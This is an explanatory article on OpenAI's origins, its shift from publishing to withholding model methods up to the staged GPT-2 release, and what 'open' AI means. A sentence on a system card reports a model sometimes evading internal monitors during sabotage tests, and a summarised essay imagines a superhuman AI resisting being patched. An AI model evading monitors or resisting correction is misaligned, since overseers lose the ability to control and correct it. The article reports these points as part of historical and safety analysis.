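# The origins of OpenAI, the turn to closed AI research, and what outsiders can know about frontier methods

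## What does it mean for AI research to be open or closed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is open when outsiders can read about its methods and, in the best cases, repeat them. It is closed when the organisation that did the work keeps the methods private, even if it sells the resulting product to millions of people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. Within eight years it had stopped describing how it built its main models, and most of its leading competitors now keep their methods private too.

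The dispute over open and closed AI research mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's method covers its architecture, training data, training procedure and the computing power used. "Open" is ambiguous because a developer can publish some of these things and withhold the rest, and because outsiders may be unable to rebuild a model that anyone can use.

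### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Developers start by choosing an architecture, which is the layout of the network. Training then runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights wherever the output is wrong, so nobody has to write the model's abilities in by hand. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, which relies on an "attention" mechanism to pick out the most relevant parts of the input, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The general design is public, but a developer can publish or withhold the details of its own variant, including the number of weights. The variant matters more than it once did because architectures have drifted away from the textbook transformer,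 as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The index scores AI companies each year on 100 items of disclosure.

Developers get training data by crawling the web, licensing archives, paying people to write examples and generating text with other models. They then remove duplicates and filter what is left. A developer could publish anything from a one-line description of this data to the dataset itself. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the dataset for its Olmo 3 models. The release, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), includes the mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) prepared for the first stage of training and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI ticked a box on a European Union form to report that it used more than 10 trillion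 tokens of text.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model repeatedly predicts text or other data, and its weights change slightly each time. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Olmo 3 is a much smaller example. Its larger version, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days of pretraining and nine of later training on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. That sum covers one run and excludes the research that produced the training recipe. A developer could publish the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations), the hardware, the settings, the code, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

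Pretraining yields a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Developers make it useful through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the better answers the model produces. A program can check answers in mathematics or code, while rewards for tone and helpfulness usually come from human preferences. Many models also learn through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that precedes the answer. A developer may also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers could publish the examples, the reward rules and the name of the stronger model, but these details have become a bigger part of what they keep secret. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly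 come from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, so a paper that covered only architecture and pretraining would now miss much of what makes a model good.

The developer tests the model throughout this process, and more intensively before release. It measures the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and probes it for dangerous abilities. It can publish the scores alone, or add the exact prompts and scoring code so that others can run the same test.

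The last stage is release. The developer builds a product around the model, with an interface and filters, and often uses the model in its own work before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. Outsiders may then be able to download the weights, or they may only get access through an API, a paid connection that lets them send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the company's machines.

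### Five things "open" can mean

"Open" can refer to ideas, code, weights, data or access. A developer opens its ideas by explaining a technique in a paper, and its code by publishing the software for training or running a model. Open weights let anyone run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Open data lets others see what the model was trained on. Open access means only that the public can use the finished model.

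*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options for releasing a system on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. The scale works well for describing who can use a finished system, but less well for a company that publishes its ideas and gives no access to the model, or does the reverse. Access to the same underlying model can also vary by user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic limits direct use of Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations.

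DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is open in its weights but largely closed in its training data and training code. Anyone can download the weights, run and modify the model, and build a business on it. DeepSeek also disclosed a fair amount about the model's design and some information about the computing behind it. But on the five items that Wan and colleagues use to score disclosure about the make-up of training data, DeepSeek earned one point, for stating the size of the dataset. It also didn't publish code that would let others train the model; of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM did. Outsiders therefore couldn't reproduce R1 from what DeepSeek released.

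Such a model is usually called open-weight. An open-source model, in the stricter sense, comes with enough weights, code and information about data for others to study, modify and rebuild it. Companies often blur this distinction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that developers may have good reasons, such as privacy and competition, to withhold some components, and asks only that they state which ones they are sharing. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly criticizes treating "open" as a synonym for "open weights".

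Withholding training data harms research. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on open-weight models whose earlier training data outsiders haven't seen. If that data contains the test questions, rewarding a model on spurious grounds can raise its score as much as rewarding it for correct answers. Researchers might then credit a new training technique with an improvement that came from the hidden data.

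### Papers, technical reports and system cards

A research paper allows replication if a reader with the necessary skill and computers could repeat the work and compare results. For a language model, this requires the data or a way to reconstruct them, the code, the settings and the test procedure. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a language model built with AMD's chips, meets this standard because its release includes checkpoints from every major training stage, the data mixtures, the training code and the evaluation protocols.

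That document is called a technical report, as are many documents that give too little detail for anyone to replicate the work. A technical report is a developer's own paper on a model, and no rule fixes its contents. It may give a complete recipe, or only benchmark charts and a few remarks on training. Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a technical report or a model card but leave out basics such as the model's size and architecture.

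Model cards date from a 2018 proposal for documenting individual machine-learning models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the later idea of system cards, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, so describing the model alone is not enough. Frontier companies' system cards are now long accounts of tested abilities, risks and safeguards, and they can be candid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The same card has two short paragraphs on how the company made the model. They mention "diverse datasets", filtering and reinforcement learning, in terms that would fit almost any current reasoning model.

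Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the same proportions, with a section on training data and process that fills less than one of its more than 200 pages. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the preceding pair of Claude models, notes the lengthy system card that came with them but lists the parameter count (roughly, the number of weights), architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A system card is closer to a safety file than to a scientific paper.

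### Publishing around 2015

Ten years earlier, the field worked very differently. Researchers posted preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) online and presented their work at conferences more than in journals. The biggest conference was Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS. Companies took part just as university departments did. MacDailyNews (2015), quoting a Bloomberg Businessweek article by Jack Clark, reported that employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM presented papers at the 2014 meeting, and that Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were on the programme for 2015.

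Researchers and companies also shared code. Academics already had free packages such as Torch when Google released TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, in November 2015. In its *TensorFlow* announcement, Google licensed the software for anyone to use and promised that its research team would share working versions of its published ideas. Snyder (2015) noted in Fortune that Facebook and Microsoft had made similar moves.

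Companies also had self-interested reasons to be open. Good researchers were scarce, and they wanted to publish to keep their standing among their peers. Free software also helped with recruiting. An article in the Macau Daily Times pointed out that TensorFlow would train future recruits on Google's own tools and let the company spot the best outside contributors.

Apple was the exception. It barred its researchers from publishing, and this seems to have made it harder to recruit. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy", and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal thought that the strongest people would avoid "a closed environment where it's all secret", as 9to5Mac (2015) reported. Apple also told its AI staff to lock their offices whenever they left, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering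 AI development, report says*. These accounts all come from one Bloomberg article, and professors have their own reasons to dislike secrecy, so alone they would be weak evidence. But Apple dropped the ban in December 2016, which Fortune (2016) described as a response to criticism from scientists and to the difficulty of attracting top talent.

The companies did not give away their data, machines or people. Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London start-up, in January 2014 shows how much that left in private hands. DeepMind had about 50 employees and no product, according to Fortune (2014). Reports of the price ranged from a little over $400 million to the $643 million given in Robohub's *Google adds to DeepMind, acquiring 2 UK startups* (2014). Rivals could already read about DeepMind's best-known result, because a month before the sale it had published a paper on software that learned seven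 Atari video games from the screen alone and beat an expert human at three of them.

Google was paying for the people who might produce the next such paper. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Bengio roughly estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, the branch of the field that uses many-layered neural networks. Many of them were still graduate students. He thought a dozen worked at DeepMind, so if he was right, buying the company brought Google about a quarter of the world's experts. Google had already hired Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three scientists usually named as founders of deep learning, part-time and with several of his students. Even before the DeepMind deal, Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, put the company's share of the leading experts in all of machine learning at "less than 50 percent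 but certainly more than 5 percent". He said they were drawn by Google's computing power, large teams and data, which included a copy of the Web.

USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) reports that Facebook lost the bidding for DeepMind. Facebook had already recruited Yann LeCun, another of the three founders, to run its own laboratory, and only Bengio stayed entirely in a university. So the field had open ideas and a lot of open code, but a few companies held most of what was needed to use them at scale. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* reported that OpenAI's backers announced their non-profit during the December 2015 NIPS conference.

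### Knowing what a model can do and knowing how its developer made it

Frontier companies today tell the public far more about what their models can do than about how they made them. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of their model's abilities. The average score was 9.2 on the 34 items about how a company built its model, which include data, computing power and training methods. Commercial interest explains a good part of the gap, since high benchmark scores help sell a model, while revealing how it was built helps competitors.

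Outsiders with API access can also test a model's abilities by giving it new problems and counting the correct answers, without knowing anything about its training. The training recipe is much harder for them to discover. Knowing the recipe would not be enough to tell what the model can do, because developers do not program the abilities directly and also have to run tests to learn what training has produced.

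Still, the two kinds of knowledge are connected, because the meaning of a benchmark score depends on whether the problems were in the model's training data. Researchers can check this for Olmo 3 by searching the data. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers of their published scores have to guess how many of the correctly answered problems were in that data.

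## Why was OpenAI founded as an open research organisation?

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from being the only company with powerful AI, and to do that they had to hire researchers whom Google and Facebook could pay far more. Promising open research helped them do both. In private, though, the founders treated openness as a policy for the early years, and were discussing what to withhold before the organisation had a name.

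Most of the evidence is in emails between Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), and the researchers they recruited. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these emails. Many became public through Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of course, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI published others in its own defence. People in a dispute therefore selected what the public can read, but the founders wrote the emails years before the dispute began, so they are better evidence of motive than what the same people later told the court.

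### From first email to launch

In the earliest of the emails, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court file, Altman told Musk on 25 May 2015 that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that it could attract many of the top 50 or so people. A non-profit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world", and the staff would be paid like people at a successful start-up. Musk replied within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation".

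A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work on "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. Five people would decide how to use it when the proper use was unclear: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. On openness, Altman wrote only that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered, "Agree on all".

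By 22 November Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had drafted an announcement. He wanted it to appeal above all to researchers, and to present the laboratory as "a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". Musk wanted it to appeal to the general public too, and to include a larger funding figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, which Musk thought would sound hopeless next to the spending of Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

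The founders still had no name for the organisation. Brockman and Altman liked "Cogito", and Musk said he would support it, according to emails published by Internal Tech Emails. On 3 December Musk suggested "Open AI Institute".

Five days later, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Both wrote that the aim was to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", and neither mentioned safety. Both also admitted that the pay was lower than others would offer. In the published version, the founders wrote instead that "the work is difficult".

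### What OpenAI promised on 11 December 2015

Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted OpenAI's announcement the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The announcement said that OpenAI's researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that any OpenAI patents "will be shared with the world". OpenAI also promised to collaborate freely with other institutions.

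This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because encouraging researchers to publish papers and code doesn't oblige an organisation to release any particular result. The promise on patents is firmer, since OpenAI wrote that they "will" be shared, but it set no terms for sharing them and might never have had any. The founders didn't mention datasets or the weights of trained models.

Readers understood the promise more broadly. In *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, published the same day, Higginbotham (2015) reported in Fortune that OpenAI would make any advances public. Altman encouraged this reading in a December interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone" and that even an AI surpassing human intelligence would be open source. Three weeks earlier, he had been privately planning a rule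 for holding back dangerous technology.

The 2015 announcement originally contained one qualification that is missing from OpenAI's current web copy. Conn's reprint has the phrase that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which MIT Technology Review also quoted on 12 December. The web copy has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The sentence on papers, code and patents is the same in both.

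It is hard to tell when or why the word "safely" disappeared. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter phrase on 17 December 2015, so OpenAI may have edited its page within a week, or Alexander may have cut the word to make the quotation less awkward. I doubt OpenAI made the edit to misrepresent its history, because the change makes its original position look more open than it was, and the company has spent years arguing the opposite.

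### A rival to Google

Opposition to Google is the best documented of the founders' motives. Altman began with it in May 2015, and Musk kept raising it after OpenAI was founded. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating such a mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years.

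Altman and Musk gave similar accounts at the 2026 trial. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Musk traced the idea to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. Musk said the "open" in the name stood for "open source", and that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterpoint to Google, according to Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026), in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* reports that he chose that form by asking what the opposite of Google would be. He told The Economist much the same in July 2026 and conceded that the plan may have backfired, according to The News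 International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

Musk's account is too simple. Google was already publishing papers and sharing code in 2015, so another laboratory that did the same would have differed from it mainly in who owned the results. Altman wrote about ownership in his May email and did not mention publishing.

### Spreading power

The founders also believed that AI would be safer if many people had it. In June 2015 Altman called this "the distributed version of the future", and in the announcement he and his colleagues described AI as "an extension of individual human wills". In April 2016 Musk wrote to an aide that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", adding that "that is why we created OpenAI". Altman testified ten years later that the founders didn't want any one person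 in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across every subject.

Their early plans fit this ideal badly. They hoped to build the first general AI and let five people settle the hard questions about its use, which would concentrate power at least for a while. The ideal also doesn't require open research, since a company can let everybody use an AI system while keeping its methods secret. Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's research director was interpreting "open" in roughly that way.

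### Hiring against higher pay

Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the morning of 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI and was "literally cornering" recruits at the NIPS conference. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay.

Brockman gave Musk the figures the following February. OpenAI had offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000 a year, then raised it by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. The team also got a 0.25 percent stake in YC stock, worth about $260,000 at the conversion rate Brockman was using. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Among the people OpenAI was still trying to hire, Andrew Tulloch was getting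 $800,000 a year at Facebook, and Ian Goodfellow was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. DeepMind, however, had offered John Schulman $250,000, less than OpenAI's increased salary.

Brockman also mentioned Apple, which he called "a bit desperate". It was offering $550,000 in cash, and he didn't think anyone good was accepting. He gave no reason, but the remark fits researchers' complaints at the time about Apple's secrecy.

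The clearest evidence that openness served recruitment comes from Ilya Sutskever, the research director, whom Musk had helped to recruit from Google. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". A month later he told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", while large computing clusters played a less important role. On that view, OpenAI lost little by publishing, and publishing helped it attract the researchers it most needed.

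Altman remembers the pitch differently. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he says it was "just come build AGI", an aim so heretical at the time that it put off 99 percent of people and left the original thinkers. The ambition surely helped, but DeepMind, OpenAI's closest rival, shared it and also published papers. OpenAI differed from DeepMind in being independent of a large company, which may be why Brockman wanted to stress neutrality.

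### The rule that didn't reach the bylaws

On 20 November 2015 Altman proposed a formal limit on openness by email. The new non-profit's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email and Musk's reply in December 2024. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit, but he didn't comment on the release rule.

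The bylaws that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general contain no such rule. They accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), took effect on 4 January 2016, and cover elections, meetings, officers, conflicts of interest and grants in 11 pages. They place all of the organisation's activities under the board's ultimate direction, so the directors had the authority to stop a release, but no clause required staff to ask them first. The board also differed from Altman's plan, at least by 2017. The form lists him and Musk as directors but not Sutskever, whom he had meant to include.

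A looser condition did survive in the certificate of incorporation, under which OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

### Hassabis sends Musk an essay

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk about OpenAI, whose founders he had seen "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews. He presumed Musk realised that this was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and wrote that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a blog post and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had an obvious interest in the matter, because DeepMind was the laboratory that OpenAI most wanted to beat. His name was blacked out when OpenAI first released the exchange, but the 2026 trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as the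 sender.

The post was Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written six days after OpenAI's launch. It opens with a parable in which a group of elites in the 1920s fears that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If the bomb is built slightly wrong, it destroys a hemisphere. The plan prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

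He then describes AI development as a race between "Dr. Good", who will test a system for as long as safety requires, and "Dr. Amoral", who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join the careful side and give it a lead long enough to do the safety work. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, because anyone as careless as Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them immediately without testing them.

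How much this matters depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Alexander thinks this is plausible because it took some twenty million years to get from cows to early humans, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He also argues that human intelligence seems to be held back by crude limits, such as the size of a head that can pass through the birth canal. Computers have no such limits, so once researchers have the basic principles, adding more simulated neurons might be enough to take AI far past human ability. In a hard takeoff, there would be no long period in which many people owned comparable AIs.

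The other assumption is that advanced AI will be hard to control. Discussing who will "use" a superhuman AI presupposes that somebody can control it. Software rarely works as intended the first time. Google can patch a mapping program that directs drivers off a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Developers would have to find the faults while the system was still weak. That takes time, and publishing their research would let somebody else build a stronger system before they finished.

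Alexander then argues that openness would bring few benefits in return. Microsoft once dominated computing and still lost ground to competitors. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor would probably get AI too. Governments can break up or regulate a monopoly. A company could escape their control only if its AI became overwhelmingly powerful before they noticed. That would be a hard takeoff, in which case sharing the research with everyone would be foolish. He considers even a world ruled by Google much better than human extinction.

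He grants that OpenAI's approach makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. In 2015 he was more certain that AI wouldn't develop this way than he is in the text now on his blog. In the Future of Life Institute's repost he states outright that he expects fast and dangerous progress, while in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) he only asks what would follow if progress weren't slow and control weren't easy. Both versions end with his hope that OpenAI has a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, which Altman's missing bylaw would have provided.

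### The founders' answer

Levy had already asked the founders whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil", and Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good, and that many AIs would similarly stop "the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

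This argument holds only if the AIs are roughly equal in power, their owners can control them, and defenders can act in time, though one attacker may need to succeed only once. In a hard takeoff, whoever got there first would be far ahead of everyone else, and if control failed, nobody would be directing the AIs that were supposed to keep order. So Altman and Alexander disagreed less about the value of openness than about how quickly AI would improve and whether people could control it. Bill Hibbard, another advocate of open-source AI, contested the speed. His reply to Alexander's essay, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), pointed to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need.

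When Musk forwarded him Hassabis's email, Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning rather than using the many-AIs argument. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would make things easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the organisation's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". His remark about recruitment followed. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, less than an hour after Hassabis's email.

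Sutskever's answer assumes that a laboratory will notice it is getting close to building AI early enough to stop publishing, but a hard takeoff would give it the least warning. The laboratory also can't take back what it has already published. The need for hardware, which Sutskever mentions, reduces the danger somewhat, since only a few organisations could have used a published method at that scale, but those were the rivals that worried Musk.

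OpenAI cited the exchange in its March 2024 post as proof that Musk understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the body of the post, it cut off Sutskever's sentence just before the words about recruitment. One "Yup" to a paragraph containing several claims would be weak evidence on its own, but Musk agreed to the same position again that spring, in a longer and more careful form.

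In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a draft reply. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach "in the short term", but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Asked about putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible, Brockman repeated the argument that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

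OpenAI's descriptions of itself soon shifted from sharing AI to sharing its benefits. On a mission page from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised to make the benefits of AGI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2017 registration form has nearly the same phrase, followed by the statement that OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

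## How did OpenAI stop publishing its methods?

OpenAI closed its research over about five years. In 2019 it held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months. In 2020 it published a paper on GPT-3 detailed enough for others to copy the design, but it never released the model's weights. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing even the model's size. OpenAI at first publicly cited the risk of misuse, and later also cited money and competition. Private emails show that its leaders were worried about money and competition before any of these models existed.

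### Computing power becomes the bottleneck

OpenAI had seemed to see little disadvantage in publishing while Sutskever believed that AI was held back more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of machines. By mid-2017, when OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, he considered machines far more important than he had before. In an email to Musk that OpenAI later released, he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, a large cluster only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and Sutskever thought that the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

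In July 2017, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run them. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He thought OpenAI's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. The non-profit's donations were far below that sum.

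Musk raised a different worry that month after reading about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, suggesting this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later become a government project. Neither man mentioned publishing, but a laboratory that fears theft by a foreign state has an obvious reason to publish less. The talks about a for-profit company collapsed in September, after Musk asked for a majority of the shares and initial control.

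### Karpathy and Brockman on publishing

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart on 31 January 2018. The chart showed how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and asked Karpathy what he would do.

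Karpathy's reply, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains the clearest early argument against open research. He thought that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. A competitor could re-implement a published algorithm almost immediately, but the algorithm would achieve little without scale, so the laboratory with the most computing power would gain the most from everyone's papers. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google and kept working in the open, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

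OpenAI's founders had hoped that an open laboratory would weaken Google's lead, but Karpathy warned that openness might extend it. He didn't mention that OpenAI could also benefit from Google's research. Google's researchers had published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Karpathy wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla, his employer, "as its cash cow", and didn't recommend secrecy. With enough money, OpenAI could have competed and kept publishing. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right".

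Brockman responded to the chart by writing to Musk on the same day, "We don't encourage paper writing." OpenAI had promised in 2015 to encourage it, but was not trying to maximise the number of papers that conferences accepted. Brockman had a reason to play down papers, since he was defending OpenAI's poor showing in a count of them. He still expected OpenAI to have the field's highest ratio of accepted papers to authors. Its researchers were still publishing, but he now measured success by working systems, such as the Dota 2 player.

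The same email lists what OpenAI had to do to keep the "moral high ground", which Brockman called its biggest tool. One item was to be "perceived as a place that provides public good to the research community" and to keep other laboratories open by example.

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI's Charter, a one-page set of principles that Timelines Wiki dates to 9 April 2018, was its first public statement that it would publish less. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. Altman had sent Musk a draft containing the quoted sentence a week earlier, and Musk, who had left the board in February, answered "Sounds fine".

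The Charter gives safety and security as the only reasons for publishing less. It does not include Karpathy's argument from competition, which Musk had endorsed two months earlier. The Charter also warns of a competitive race in which nobody has time for safety precautions, and it commits OpenAI to stop competing with any careful project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. It does not say how OpenAI would decide which results were too dangerous to publish, or who would decide.

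Altman was meanwhile looking for investors. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that four or five large companies might accept a capped return on their money. She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". Zilis was summarizing what Altman had told her, but her account suggests a conflict with open research, because investors have little reason to pay for access to technology that OpenAI is about to publish.

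OpenAI announced the new structure on 11 March 2019. OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit's board, would take investment and employ most of the staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said it would need "many billions of dollars" for computing and staff and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. The draft didn't mention publishing, but it said OpenAI's day-to-day work would stay the same and that it would focus on new technology, "not commercial products", though it was open to licensing.

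Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said in its announcement that building a product was the obvious way to cover its computing costs, but that doing so would change its focus. It intended instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. A licence is worth more if competitors cannot get the technology for free, so from then on OpenAI had a direct financial reason to keep its best models private.

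If Tech Brew's account is right, the deal also weakened the Charter's safeguard against racing, a promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it instead. Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, had pushed for that promise. According to his notes, he discovered as the deal was closing that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

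OpenAI first put the Charter's sentence into practice with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a paper that described the architecture and explained that it had chosen the pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well. It released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code.

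OpenAI said in its announcement that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It quoted its Charter and called the decision an experiment. It also admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, so it could only hope to give people time to prepare.

It then released the larger versions one at a time:

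| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released model |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while obstructing reproducible science. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, that OpenAI should release the model to protect the public. He wrote that people had learned to distrust doctored photographs because Photoshop was everywhere, and that they would learn to distrust generated text the same way. Others pointed out that well-funded propagandists could train such a model themselves, so the policy mostly kept the model from academics.

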